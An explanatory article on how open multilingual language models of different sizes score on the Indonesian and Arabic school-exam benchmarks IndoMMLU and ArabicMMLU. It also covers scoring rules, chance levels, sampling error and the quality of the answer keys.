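# Open multilingual models on school and professional exams: what model size buys and what it does not

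## Which models and exams are compared, and what does a score mean?

A large language model is a program that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It computes these probabilities using its parameters, which are numbers set during training. A model's size is its parameter count, given in millions (M) or billions (B). A model is open if its developer publishes the parameters for download, which lets outside researchers run it themselves and see the exact probability it gives to any answer.

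Developers trained the first large language models mostly on English text. From 2020 on, several groups released open families of models meant for many languages, with each family offering one design in several sizes. School exams were an obvious test of how much these models knew outside English. Much of the early evidence comes from two exam collections. *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia* (Koto, Aisyah and colleagues, 2023) introduced IndoMMLU, and *ArabicMMLU* (Koto, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced its Arabic counterpart. Both studies tested largely the same families of open multilingual models, ranging from 300 million parameters to 65 billion in the Indonesian study and 40 billion in the Arabic one.

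The natural way to measure how model size affects scores is to compare models of different sizes from the same family. If two models share a design and training text and differ only in size, any gap between their scores comes from size. Real families vary widely in how closely they meet that condition.

### The model families

| Family | Sizes | Architecture | Languages | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
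| BLOOM (base), BLOOMZ (instruction-tuned) | 560M, 1.1B, 1.7B, 3B, 7.1B, 176B | decoder-only | 46, plus 13 programming languages | 341B; 366B for the 176B model |
| mT5 (base), mT0 (instruction-tuned) | 300M, 580M, 1.2B, 3.7B, 13B | encoder-decoder | 101 | about 1 trillion at every size |
| XGLM | 564M, 1.7B, 2.9B, 7.5B | decoder-only | 30 | up to 500B |
| LLaMA 1 | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | decoder-only | mainly English | 1.0 trillion for 7B and 13B; 1.4 trillion for 33B and 65B |
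| LLaMA 2 (sizes in the Arabic study) | 7B, 13B | decoder-only | mainly English | 2 trillion |
| Falcon | 7B, 40B, 180B | decoder-only | mainly English | 1.5 trillion for 7B; 1 trillion for 40B; 3.5 trillion for 180B |

A decoder-only model handles question and answer as one stream and always predicts the next token. An encoder-decoder model processes the whole input with one half and produces the output with the other. The training task differs too. Google's researchers trained mT5, an encoder-decoder model, to fill in short runs of hidden tokens that made up 15% of the text (Xue, Constant and colleagues, *mT5*, 2020).

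BLOOM was developed by BigScience, an open collaboration with more than 1,200 registered participants. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists the amount of text in each language in the model's 1.61-terabyte training set, which is unusual. Meta's XGLM is almost as well documented. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2021) lists the amount of text collected for each language, and Hugging Face's *XGLM-1.7B* page adds the proportions used in training.

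| | English | Arabic | Indonesian | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, share of bytes | 30.0% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.15% |
| XGLM, share of tokens | 32.6% | 1.0% | 1.25% | 0.43% |

The BLOOM row is measured in bytes and the XGLM row in tokens, so small differences between them mean little. In the XGLM data, an Arabic token takes up about 5.6 bytes and an English one about 4.4, which suggests that BLOOM's 4.6% for Arabic would be somewhat smaller if measured in tokens. If BLOOM's byte share for Indonesian roughly equals its token share, its smaller models trained on about 4 billion tokens of Indonesian, against about 6 billion for XGLM. These amounts are close enough that they are unlikely to explain any difference between the two families on Indonesian exams.

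XGLM's higher figure for Basque needs a different caveat, because the model must have trained on the same Basque text about twenty times. Meta upsampled the scarcer languages, meaning that it drew on them more often than their natural share of the data. Basque made up 0.43% of training, or about 2.2 billion tokens over a full run of 500 billion, but the collection held only 105 million tokens of Basque. Lin and colleagues also disclose that they oversampled Korean, Finnish, Thai and four other languages by mistake, and that rerunning the training to measure the effect would have cost too much. Korean ended up with 8.1% of training, eight times Arabic's share, although its collection was less than twice as large as Arabic's.

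To train mT5, Xue and colleagues sampled text from each language with probability proportional to its number of pages raised to the power 0.3. A language with a thousandth as many pages as another therefore supplies about an eighth as much training text, rather than a thousandth as it would if sampling were proportional to page count. They describe the choice of sampling rates as a zero-sum game, because sampling a small language more often means sampling a large one less.

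All of this balancing is meant to help low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training, however many people speak them. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers, several times as many as Catalan, but Meta's collection held 389 million tokens of Javanese and 7,076 million of Catalan.

*LLaMA* (2023) set out to show that public data alone could produce a state-of-the-art model, and *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Falcon LLM Team, 2023) describes models trained mostly on web pages. Neither project aimed at broad language coverage. The Arabic exam study calls LLaMA 2 and Falcon English-centric, and the Indonesian study suggests that the training data of LLaMA and Falcon contain no Indonesian. The comparison includes these models because they are large, which makes them a good test of whether more parameters can make up for a lack of training text in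 the exam's language.

### Which families isolate size

The mT5 family gives the cleanest comparison of model sizes. All five models trained for a million steps on the same mixture, about a trillion tokens each, so they differ in little besides parameter count. BLOOM is almost as good. Its five smaller models trained on the same 341 billion tokens, and only the 176B model trained on another 25 billion, taken from repeated data. The exam studies use BLOOMZ only up to 7.1B, so this difference does not affect them.

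The four XGLM models in the paper share the same 30 languages, but the 2.9B model has 48 layers, while the much larger 7.5B model has 32. Lin and colleagues chose the deeper layout for efficiency and returned to the ordinary one when the 7.5B model failed to train with it. A fifth model, XGLM-4.5B, is a worse problem for comparisons by size. Both exam studies include it in the series, but Hugging Face's *XGLM-4.5B* page lists 134 languages in its training data, so it should be left out of any trend line.

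In LLaMA 1, size is confounded with data only between the 13B and 33B models, where the larger model was also trained on 40% more text. The 7B and 13B models were trained on the same number of tokens, as were the 33B and 65B models. (The Indonesian study lists the 33B model as "30B"; *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey, gives the four sizes as 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion.) The two LLaMA 2 models were trained on equal amounts of text. Falcon 40B was trained on fewer tokens than Falcon 7B, and Falcon 180B was trained on far more than either. Any rise in score from Falcon 7B to 40B therefore can't be due to more total text, but the Falcon models are still not a controlled experiment.

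Even in a clean family, the size on a model's label is a rough measure. Multilingual models need big vocabularies, and every vocabulary entry has its own row of parameters. These rows take up a larger share of the smallest models, which are in effect smaller than their labels indicate. In BLOOM, which has 250,680 entries, the rows make up about 46% of all parameters in the 560M model and about 15% in the 7.1B model. Without them, the 7.1B model is 20 times as large as the 560M model, compared with 12.6 times according to the labels.

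Parameter counts are even less reliable for comparing models from different families. In an encoder-decoder model, the question passes through one half of the parameters and the answer through the other. Xue and colleagues note that mT5 has about twice the parameters of an encoder-only model that needs roughly the same compute for a classification task. So mT0 at 13B can't simply be treated as twice the size of BLOOMZ at 7.1B. Parameter count is also a weak guide to performance in English, where LLaMA at 13B outperformed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which is more than ten times its size.

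### Base models and instruction tuning

All these families start as base models, trained only to predict text. A base model given an exam question continues it with whatever its training text makes probable, which may be an answer, another question or a page footer. Instruction tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on tasks phrased as instructions, each with its answer. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) call it multitask finetuning in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*. They applied it to BLOOM and mT5, using tasks in 46 languages, and named the results BLOOMZ and mT0. The extra training ran for 13 billion tokens, about 4% of what BLOOM's smaller models had already trained on, and trained the models to predict only the answers, not the questions.

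In the exam tables, BLOOMZ and mT0 are instruction-tuned, while XGLM, LLaMA and Falcon are mostly base models. A gap between BLOOMZ and XGLM may come from tuning, pretraining text or design, and the score alone isn't enough to separate these causes. Some models appear in both base and tuned versions. The Arabic study tested base and tuned ("chat" or "instruct") versions of LLaMA 2 and Falcon, and the Indonesian study included Bactrian-X, which is LLaMA with further training on instructions in 52 languages.

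### What the exams contain

An exam benchmark is a fixed set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Most are modeled on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021 and compiled from existing exams in subjects such as US history and computer science. MMLU became a standard test for new models because it covers so many subjects. Researchers who wanted an equivalent in another language had two ways to get one.

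One way to build a multilingual exam is to translate an existing one. Every language then has the same questions, so a model's score in Indonesian can be compared directly with its score in English. But the questions remain American. Koto and colleagues object that a translated MMLU contains translation errors and questions about US law, but nothing about Indonesia. Lin and colleagues, who used translated tests themselves, caution that earlier work found translation leaves artifacts that inflate how well a model's ability appears to carry over from one language to another.

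The other way is to collect exam questions originally written in the language for local schools or public bodies. For IndoMMLU, seven professional teachers gathered 14,981 questions from public websites, covering levels from the first year of primary school to university entrance. Indonesian language accounts for 21% of the questions, and nine local languages and cultures account for another 25%. One question, of a kind that a translated American exam would not contain, asks about the family relationship between *anak pisang* and *induak bako*, kinship terms of the Minangkabau people of West Sumatra that are not commonly used in Indonesian. IndoMMLU excludes mathematics and questions with images.

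ArabicMMLU has 14,575 questions from eight countries, by far the most from Jordan. Subjects likely to include content specific to the Arab world, such as history, law and driving rules, account for 57.7% of the questions. Two native speakers checked 100 random questions and on average agreed with the answer key on 96% of them. The paper treats 96% as the practical ceiling, since even a perfect candidate would probably lose a few points.

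Scores on locally written exams are hard to compare across languages. The Indonesian and Arabic collections have different questions at different levels of difficulty, so a higher score on one doesn't show that a model is better in that language. Even within one language, translated and locally written exams can give different results. GPT-4, OpenAI's closed model of 2023, scored 80% on an Arabic translation of MMLU and 72.5% on ArabicMMLU. Koto and colleagues suggest the share of Arabic-specific content as one possible reason.

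The questions in both exams also come from public web pages, so some may have been in a model's training text. This concern has been raised about the closed GPT models, whose training data nobody outside OpenAI can inspect. Indonesian schools usually set the pass mark between 65 and 70.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model outputs only probabilities, so researchers need a rule for turning them into an answer to a multiple-choice question. Two rules are common, and they can give different answers for the same model on the same question.

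Under first-token scoring, the researcher prints the question and its lettered options, and then compares the probabilities of the letters as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the answer. Under full-answer scoring, the researcher computes the probability of each option's whole text, token by token, and picks the highest after an adjustment for length. The adjustment is there because every further token multiplies in another number below one, so that long answers would otherwise almost always lose. The usual version averages the logarithms of the token probabilities:

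score(option) = (1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the option, and each probability is conditional on the question and the earlier tokens. The geometric mean of the token probabilities ranks the options in the same order as this average and is easier to interpret.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of West Sumatra?" and the correct answer is B. The probabilities in this table are invented.

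| Option | Probability of the letter | Probabilities of the text, token by token | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Medan | 0.12 | Med 0.08, an 0.90 | **0.072** | 0.268 |
| B. Padang | **0.31** | Pad 0.10, ang 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.245 |
| C. Bukittinggi | 0.22 | Buk 0.05, itt 0.70, inggi 0.95 | 0.033 | **0.322** |
| D. Pekanbaru | 0.10 | Pek 0.03, anb 0.50, aru 0.90 | 0.014 | 0.238 |

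First-token scoring picks B, so the model gets the point, but full-answer scoring picks C, Bukittinggi, which is wrong. "Buk" was a less likely start than "Pad" or "Med", but the name is long and its last two tokens are nearly certain once it has begun, which raises its average. Without the length adjustment, full-answer scoring would pick A.

Both scoring rules can misrepresent what a model knows. First-token scoring requires the model to connect a letter with the text beside it, which is a separate skill from knowing the capital of West Sumatra. A model without that skill may favour one letter throughout. The rule also hides how weak a preference is. The probabilities of the four letters in the example add up to 0.75, but the rule would still record an answer if they added up to 0.01. Full-answer scoring doesn't require the model to connect letters with answers, but an answer can score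 well because it is common or easily spelled rather than because it is true.

The Indonesian study reports scores under both rules and uses first-token scoring for its main results. The Arabic study uses only first-token scoring. It compares prompts in Arabic and English, with Arabic and Latin option letters, and uses English prompts with Latin letters because that combination worked best across the models. The Indonesian study uses prompts in Indonesian. The main scores in both studies are zero-shot, meaning the prompt contains no solved examples; a few-shot prompt includes a handful.

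### Chance and sampling error

A model that guesses at random has an expected score of 1/k on a question with k options, and an exam's chance level is the average of 1/k over its questions. IndoMMLU has three to five options per question and a chance level of 24.4%, while ArabicMMLU has two to five options and a chance level of 29.0%. A score of 29% is therefore 4.6 points above chance on IndoMMLU but no better than chance on ArabicMMLU.

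Correcting for guessing makes scores more comparable. If a candidate either knows the answer or guesses blindly, the share it knows is (score − chance) / (100 − chance). A score of 40% then corresponds to knowing about 21% of the Indonesian questions but only about 15% of the Arabic ones. This estimate is rough because models also have partial knowledge, but it shows that a score in the thirties reflects little knowledge.

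A model's score depends partly on chance. If its true accuracy on questions like these is p, the standard error of its score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true accuracy of 25% and 14,981 questions, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points, so the score will fall within two standard errors, or 0.7 points, of the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

The published IndoMMLU averages are a little noisier than this because IndoMMLU gives each of 25 subjects equal weight. Indonesian language, with 3,213 questions, counts as much as Dayak Ngaju, a language of Borneo, with 109. This weighting raises the standard error near chance to about 0.5 points and gives the nine local languages and cultures 36% of the headline score, though they have 25% of the questions. ArabicMMLU weights all questions equally, and its standard error near chance is just under 0.4 points.

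So a model that scores 25.0% or 25.2% on IndoMMLU can't be told apart from one that guesses. When a study tests two dozen models, about one in twenty of those that only guess will still score more than two standard errors from chance. But BLOOMZ at 1.1B scored 22.4% on IndoMMLU, about four standard errors below chance, which is too far to put down to luck. A model could score this low by favouring a letter that is correct less often than the others, and an equally weak model could score a point or two above chance by favouring one that is correct more often.

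Scores on single subjects are much noisier. The Hindu religion exam in IndoMMLU has 150 questions, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points at a score of 25%. A model answering at random could easily score anywhere from 18% to 32%.

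## How does accuracy change with size on Indonesian and Arabic exams?

On both exams, the smallest models of every open family score at or close to chance. For BLOOMZ and mT0, accuracy then jumps by about ten points in a single step up in size and rises slowly after that. XGLM stays near chance at every size. Falcon and LLaMA, which were trained mainly on English, need tens of billions of parameters to do clearly better than guessing in Indonesian, and even then they score below much smaller multilingual models.

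### Building and checking the exams

For IndoMMLU, Koto and colleagues chose seven teachers from 70 applicants, gave them a one-hour workshop and paid each for about five days of work. The teachers recorded each question with its options, answer key, school level, grade and source page, and skipped any exam that came without a key. The researchers then compared a random sample of each teacher's questions with the source pages, found them accurately copied, and removed duplicates. This procedure catches copying errors but not errors in a website's own answer key, which would have gone into the benchmark. The benchmark covers 64 combinations of subject and school level. Primary school supplies 30% of the questions, junior high school 24%, senior high school 32% and university entrance tests 14%.

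ArabicMMLU came out a year later, and Koto and colleagues also tested its answer keys. Ten native speakers spent two months collecting more than 15,000 questions in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and 14,575 remained after repeats and questions without a key were removed. Two native speakers checked 100 questions, and their agreement with the key was 96%. With a sample that small, the true share of correct keys could plausibly be from about 90% to 98%. They could also see the key while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

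In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger check. They had two large language models grade the questions on ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the text is readable and whether the keyed answer is right. Native speakers then reviewed every question that either model had scored below seven out of ten, or on which the two models disagreed strongly. The team kept 13,727 questions and discarded 436 (3.1%), close to the share the small check had suggested. Some of the discarded questions had no correct option.

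The faulty questions are spread very unevenly across subjects. AlQadi and colleagues threw out more than 80% of the questions in some ArabicMMLU subjects, which they attribute to careless processing of the source material rather than to the subjects themselves. The overall averages are still usable with a 3% error rate, but a score on one of those subjects means very little.

### Scores by size

The table gives each model's average accuracy in percent, with first-token scoring and no solved examples in the prompt. The LLaMA rows combine two generations because the Indonesian study tested LLaMA 1 and the Arabic study tested LLaMA 2. The table omits XGLM-4.5B, which was trained on a different set of languages from the rest of its family and scored 25.0% on the Indonesian exams and 29.3% on the Arabic ones.

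| Family | Size | IndoMMLU | ArabicMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance* | | *24.4* | *29.0* |
| BLOOMZ | 560M | 24.0 | 31.9 |
| | 1.1B | 22.4 | 28.4 |
| | 1.7B | 34.4 | 37.7 |
| | 3B | 36.4 | 43.7 |
| | 7.1B | 38.0 | 47.8 |
| mT0 | 300M | 24.9 | 30.7 |
| | 580M | 25.0 | 31.2 |
| | 1.2B | 25.2 | 32.0 |
| | 3.7B | 38.2 | 41.4 |
| | 13B | 42.5 | 44.5 |
| XGLM | 564M | 25.2 | – |
| | 1.7B | 24.4 | 31.0 |
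| | 2.9B | 25.2 | 31.2 |
| | 7.5B | 24.5 | 29.5 |
| LLaMA 1 / LLaMA 2 | 7B | 25.3 | 33.4 |
| | 13B | 25.3 | 36.1 |
| | 33B | 26.5 | – |
| | 65B | 35.8 | – |
| Falcon | 7B | 25.1 | 31.1 |
| | 40B | 32.1 | 34.8 |

BLOOMZ's accuracy jumps between 1.1B and 1.7B parameters, less than a doubling in size, by 12.0 points in Indonesian and 9.3 in Arabic. mT0's accuracy jumps between 1.2B and 3.7B, by 13.0 points in Indonesian and 9.4 in Arabic. Each family jumps at the same step in both languages, even though the two exams have different questions and the families were trained on different amounts of text in the two languages. This suggests that the jump depends more on the models than on the exams. Part of it may come from learning to match a letter to an answer, which first-token scoring requires, rather than from new knowledge.

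Before the jump, increasing model size does not visibly improve scores. BLOOMZ 1.1B scores lower than BLOOMZ 560M on both exams. On ArabicMMLU, several of these small models score two or three points above chance (29.0%). The exam has so many questions that this gap is well outside sampling error, and BLOOMZ 560M's 31.9% is more than seven standard errors above chance. That does not show that the model knows much about Arabic school subjects, because a lucky preference for one answer letter could produce the same score. The drop to 28.4% at 1.1B fits a letter preference better than it fits subject knowledge.

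XGLM does not become more accurate with size. Its 7.5B model scores 24.5% in Indonesian, which is chance level, and scores slightly lower than the 1.7B model in Arabic. Koto and colleagues report that larger models score higher on ArabicMMLU, with XGLM as the exception.

In Indonesian, LLaMA 1 improves little with size until the 65B model. The 7B and 13B models score the same, and the 33B model scores only 1.2 points higher, although it also trained on 40% more text. Koto and colleagues took the poor scores of the 13B and 33B models as a hint that abilities which appear with scale in one language appear mainly in that language and its close relatives. The 65B model complicates this reading. It scored 9.3 points higher than the 33B model after training on the same number of tokens, so extra parameters alone did improve accuracy in Indonesian. But the 65B model is nearly 40 times the size of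 a BLOOMZ model with a similar score.

Falcon 40B scores 7.0 points higher than Falcon 7B in Indonesian and 3.7 points higher in Arabic, although the larger model was trained on fewer tokens. These gains are small for a nearly sixfold increase in size.

### What a doubling buys after the jump

A rise of 15.9 points from BLOOMZ 560M to BLOOMZ 7.1B, which Koto and colleagues report for Arabic, mixes the jump with the slower growth after it. To see the growth alone, it makes sense to start from the first model clearly above chance and divide the gain by the number of doublings in size:

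gain per doubling = (score of larger model − score of smaller model) / log₂(larger size / smaller size)

From 1.7B to 7.1B, BLOOMZ goes through log₂(7.1/1.7) = 2.06 doublings. It gains 3.6 points in Indonesian over that range, or 1.7 per doubling.

| Family and range | Doublings | Points per doubling, Indonesian | Points per doubling, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 1.7B to 7.1B | 2.06 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
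| mT0, 3.7B to 13B | 1.81 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

From sampling alone, the standard error is about 0.4 for the Indonesian rates and 0.3 for the Arabic ones. The true errors are probably smaller, because all the models answer the same questions. mT0's two rates are therefore too close to tell apart with confidence, while BLOOMZ's differ by far more than chance can explain.

BLOOMZ also gains less per doubling as it gets larger, which a single rate doesn't show. In Arabic, it gains 7.3 points per doubling from 1.7B to 3B and 3.3 from 3B to 7.1B. In Indonesian, the gain falls from 2.4 to 1.3 points over the same ranges. mT0 has only two sizes past the jump, so we can't tell from these scores whether its gains slow in the same way.

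BLOOMZ gained less from size in Indonesian than in Arabic, partly because IndoMMLU weights all subjects equally. On the nine local languages and cultures, its accuracy fell from 29.4% to 28.2% between 1.7B and 7.1B. On the other 16 subjects, which are ordinary school subjects, its average rose from 37.2% to 43.4%, as recomputed from the published group scores. That is 3.0 points per doubling, compared with 1.7 across all subjects, but still less than in Arabic. mT0's rate hardly changes when the local languages and cultures are excluded. BLOOM's training data held almost four times as much Arabic as Indonesian, which may explain the rest of the gap.

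### Which family comes out ahead

The weighting also affects the ranking. mT0 at 13B beats BLOOMZ at 7.1B by 4.5 points on IndoMMLU, and about 4.1 of those points come from local languages and cultures. On the other 16 subjects the models are nearly level, with mT0 at 44.1% and BLOOMZ at 43.4%. BLOOMZ leads in the sciences, 37.1% to 33.5%, while mT0 leads in the humanities and Indonesian language.

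In Arabic the order reverses. BLOOMZ at 7.1B scores 3.3 points more than mT0 at 13B and leads in all five subject groups. It also leads at the next size down, with 43.7% at 3B against 41.4% for mT0 at 3.7B. mT0's extra parameters weren't enough to make up for its other disadvantages in Arabic.

BLOOMZ and mT0 both beat Falcon 40B on both exams. Even the 1.7B version of BLOOMZ beats it, by 2.3 points in Indonesian and 2.9 in Arabic, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Falcon, which is a base model with no training in answering questions and scores higher when the prompt includes a few solved examples. Still, parameter count is clearly a poor predictor of which of two models from different families will do better. Within BLOOMZ and within mT0, the larger model always scores higher once they are past the jump.

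### Results by school grade

A pass mark is a more familiar standard than distance from chance. Koto and colleagues set it at 65%, the lower end of the usual Indonesian range. No open model came close to that on the whole exam. Even GPT-3.5, the closed OpenAI model they used for comparison, averaged 53.2%.

The grade-by-grade scores cover one subject, Indonesian language, which has questions for all twelve grades and for university entrance. mT0 at 13B and BLOOMZ passed grades 1 to 3 and failed every later grade. GPT-3.5 scored close to 90% in grade 1, fell below 75% from grade 3 on, and failed from grade 7. The paper's title, about passing only primary school, comes from this result. The grade at which a model starts to fail is uncertain by perhaps a grade or so, because the early grades have only 150 to 200 questions each, which gives a score of 65% a standard error of three to four points.

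For GPT-3.5 there are also results by school level in the other subjects. This table gives some of them, in percent.

| Level | Science | Social science | Indonesian language | Civics | Islam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 76.3 | 84.6 | 74.7 | 64.6 | 78.6 |
| Junior high | 67.8 | 73.1 | 61.8 | 65.2 | 59.9 |
| Senior high | 52.8 | 63.5 | 55.1 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| University entrance | 43.7 | 48.2 | 42.3 | – | – |

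Science, social science and language exams get steadily harder for GPT-3.5 at higher school levels, as they do for pupils. Civics exams don't, and the Islam exam is harder at junior than at senior high school. Koto and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 does relatively well at high-school level in subjects that require less analytical thinking. For a model that has memorised a lot of text, a senior civics question about an article of the constitution could be no harder than a primary one about good manners.

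A pass on the benchmark also means less than a pass at school, because the benchmark has only multiple-choice questions, while Indonesian pupils write essays and take practical exams.

The Arabic study has no pass mark, but it compares school levels. The best models found high-school questions harder than primary and middle-school ones. GPT-4 scored 61.7% on the high-school questions, against 72.5% overall, and Jais-chat, an Arabic-centric open model with 30B parameters, scored 51.2%, against 62.3% overall. University questions were easier than high-school ones. Koto and colleagues attribute this to the small number of university questions, which make up 6% of the exam. But there are 892 of them, enough to keep the standard error below two points, so small numbers would explain only a narrow gap. The choice of subjects seems at least as likely a cause. The high-school questions include physics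 and biology, while the university ones lean towards management, accounting, law and political science.

Questions that are hard for a model aren't always hard for a pupil. About a tenth of the Indonesian-language questions contain a negation, such as "except" or "which is not". BLOOMZ at 7.1B scored 39.3% on these and 50.1% on the rest. mT0 at 13B scored 5.2 points lower on the negated questions, and GPT-3.5 scored 4.7 points lower. These results can't establish that larger models cope better with negation, because they cover only three models, each from a different family, and about 320 negated questions. In Arabic, BLOOMZ scored almost 15 points lower on negated economics questions but less than one point lower on negated geography questions.

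In both studies, the better models gave higher probability to their answers in the subjects and levels where they were right more often, with correlations above 0.85 in Indonesian and above 0.9 in Arabic. This pattern would be hard to explain if BLOOMZ and mT0 owed their scores to a lucky preference for a particular answer letter.

At a rate of 2.4 points per doubling, mT0 would have needed between nine and ten further doublings, to roughly 9 trillion parameters, to go from 42.5% to a passing average of 65%. This is a crude extrapolation from two sizes, and the gains might well have slowed as the model grew, but it illustrates how little size alone improved accuracy in 2023.

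### Open models since then

Open models reached the pass mark within about a year and a half, at a size of 14 billion parameters. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (An Yang, Baosong Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports IndoMMLU results for the instruction-tuned models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and some competitors.

| Family | Size | IndoMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 56.4 |
| | 14B | 65.1 |
| | 32B | 66.4 |
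| | 72B | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8B | 53.9 |
| | 70B | 67.5 |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 9B | 61.7 |

Qwen2.5 at 7B scores 18 points more than BLOOMZ did at nearly the same size, and Qwen2.5 at 14B scores about 23 points more than mT0 at 13B. The Qwen team ran the exam in its own evaluation suite, so a difference of a point or two from the 2023 scores would not be meaningful, but these gaps are much larger. Qwen2.5 was also trained on 18 trillion tokens, over 50 times as many as BLOOM's smaller models.

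Size still helped within the new families, and by more than in the old ones. Llama 3.1 gained 4.3 points per doubling between 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 gained 3.8 between 7B and 72B. But two thirds of Qwen2.5's total gain came from the doubling from 7B to 14B. After that, each doubling added about 1.8 points, much the same as for BLOOMZ. These scores are from late 2024, so they probably understate what open models can do in Indonesian now.

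The Arabic scores run up to 2026 and come from two groups. AlQadi and colleagues tested models on their cleaned version of ArabicMMLU. *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) uses the original exam to compare the team's new Arabic-centric 8B and 70B models, trained from scratch, with other open models. All the models in the table are instruction-tuned. Some of the largest Qwen3.5 models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the table gives the active part in brackets.

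| Family | Size | Cleaned exam | Original exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B | 38.5 | – |
| | 4B | 53.6 | – |
| | 9B | 64.1 | – |
| | 27B | 69.5 | – |
| | 122B (10B active) | 73.2 | – |
| | 397B (17B active) | 77.5 | – |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 38.8 | – |
| | 4B | 48.1 | 36.0 |
| | 12B | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| | 27B | 66.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| | 14B | 60.4 | – |
| | 72B | 73.8 | 71.4 |
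| Jais 2 | 8B | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| | 70B | 81.3 | 80.3 |

The 8B version of Jais 2 scores about the same on ArabicMMLU as GPT-4 did in the original study, 72.5%. The 70B version reaches 80%, perhaps 16 points below the ceiling set by faulty answer keys. MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that produced ArabicMMLU, also helped develop Jais 2, so an outside test is useful. AlQadi and colleagues work at the Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the competing Falcon models, and they also found that Jais 2 scored higher on this exam than every other model they tested.

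Qwen3.5 has the longest series of sizes, and its gains shrink as the models get larger. It gains 6.5 points per doubling in size from 0.8B to 4B, 3.4 from 9B to 27B, and about 2.1 from 27B to 397B. The last rate is hard to interpret because the 397B model uses only 17B parameters at a time. A 35B version of Qwen3.5 with 3B active parameters scored 62.7%, slightly less than the ordinary 9B model, so accuracy doesn't depend only on total parameters. Jais 2 gains between 2.3 and 2.4 points per doubling from 8B to 70B on every version of the exam.

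Smaller models from one family can also still match or beat larger models from another. The 8B Jais 2 model scores higher than the 122B Qwen3.5 model and about the same as the 72B Qwen2.5 model. Across all their Arabic tests, AlQadi and colleagues found that larger models generally did better up to about 70B, but not reliably beyond that.

Some of the irregularities are probably artefacts of testing. The stronger models score 0.5 to 2.5 points higher on the cleaned exam than on the original, about what one would expect from removing questions with faulty answer keys. The small models' scores differ by more than cleaning 3% of the questions can explain. Gemma 3 at 4B scored 48.1% in one test and 36.0% in the other, and Qwen2.5 at 7B differs by seven points in the opposite direction. For models of this size, differences in the test set-up evidently matter more than a doubling of parameters,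 so the steep rises between 4B and 12B in the table are somewhat suspect.

A few large models fared even worse. On the cleaned exam, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 33.8% at 20B and 27.6% at 120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 35.3% at 8B and 37.2% at 235B. AlQadi and colleagues attribute the 20B gpt-oss result to limited ability in Arabic. Limited Arabic can't be the general explanation, because they had chosen a version of the same 235B Qwen3 model to judge the quality of the questions, partly for its strong Arabic. The scoring method is a more likely cause. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the answer options, and they let models write out their reasoning only on tests with free-form answers. A model trained to reason first, or to open its reply in some other way, may give none of the options a meaningful probability at the start of its reply, and it would then score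 near chance even if it could answer the questions correctly.

The higher scores have a different weakness, which is that the models may have seen the questions in training. Both exams have been downloadable with their answer keys since publication, so models trained in 2025 and 2026 have had far more opportunity to see them than BLOOMZ or mT0 had. The effect on scores is unknown. It could also distort the comparison by size, since larger models generally memorise more of their training text.

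## Does the jump from chance depend on how answers are scored?

The jump depends heavily on scoring for BLOOMZ, and less so for mT0. Between 1.1B and 1.7B parameters, BLOOMZ's accuracy on the Indonesian exams rises by 12.0 points under first-token scoring, which compares the probabilities of the option letters, but by only 2.1 points under full-answer scoring, which compares the probabilities of the options' texts. mT0's jump shrinks from 13.0 points to 6.0 under full-answer scoring. So much of BLOOMZ's apparent gain in knowledge is probably the model learning to answer with a letter, while mT0's gain seems to involve more than that.

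### The two rules side by side

Koto and colleagues scored all the open models on IndoMMLU both ways. The prompt listed the options in both cases, so only the scoring differed. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and chance is 24.4%. Bactrian-X is an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA 1.

| Family | Size | First-token | Full-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 560M | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| | 1.1B | 22.4 | 26.2 |
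| | 1.7B | 34.4 | 28.3 |
| | 3B | 36.4 | 30.0 |
| | 7.1B | 38.0 | 30.5 |
| mT0 | 300M | 24.9 | 27.8 |
| | 580M | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| | 1.2B | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| | 3.7B | 38.2 | 34.2 |
| | 13B | 42.5 | 36.4 |
| XGLM | 564M | 25.2 | 26.8 |
| | 1.7B | 24.4 | 26.9 |
| | 2.9B | 25.2 | 26.9 |
| | 7.5B | 24.5 | 27.6 |
| LLaMA 1 | 7B | 25.3 | 27.0 |
| | 13B | 25.3 | 27.4 |
| | 33B | 26.5 | 27.7 |
| | 65B | 35.8 | 29.7 |
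| Falcon | 7B | 25.1 | 26.8 |
| | 40B | 32.1 | 28.2 |
| Bactrian-X | 7B | 25.7 | 27.0 |
| | 13B | 30.3 | 27.8 |

Every model that scored below 27% with letters did better with full texts, and every model that scored above 30% with letters did worse.

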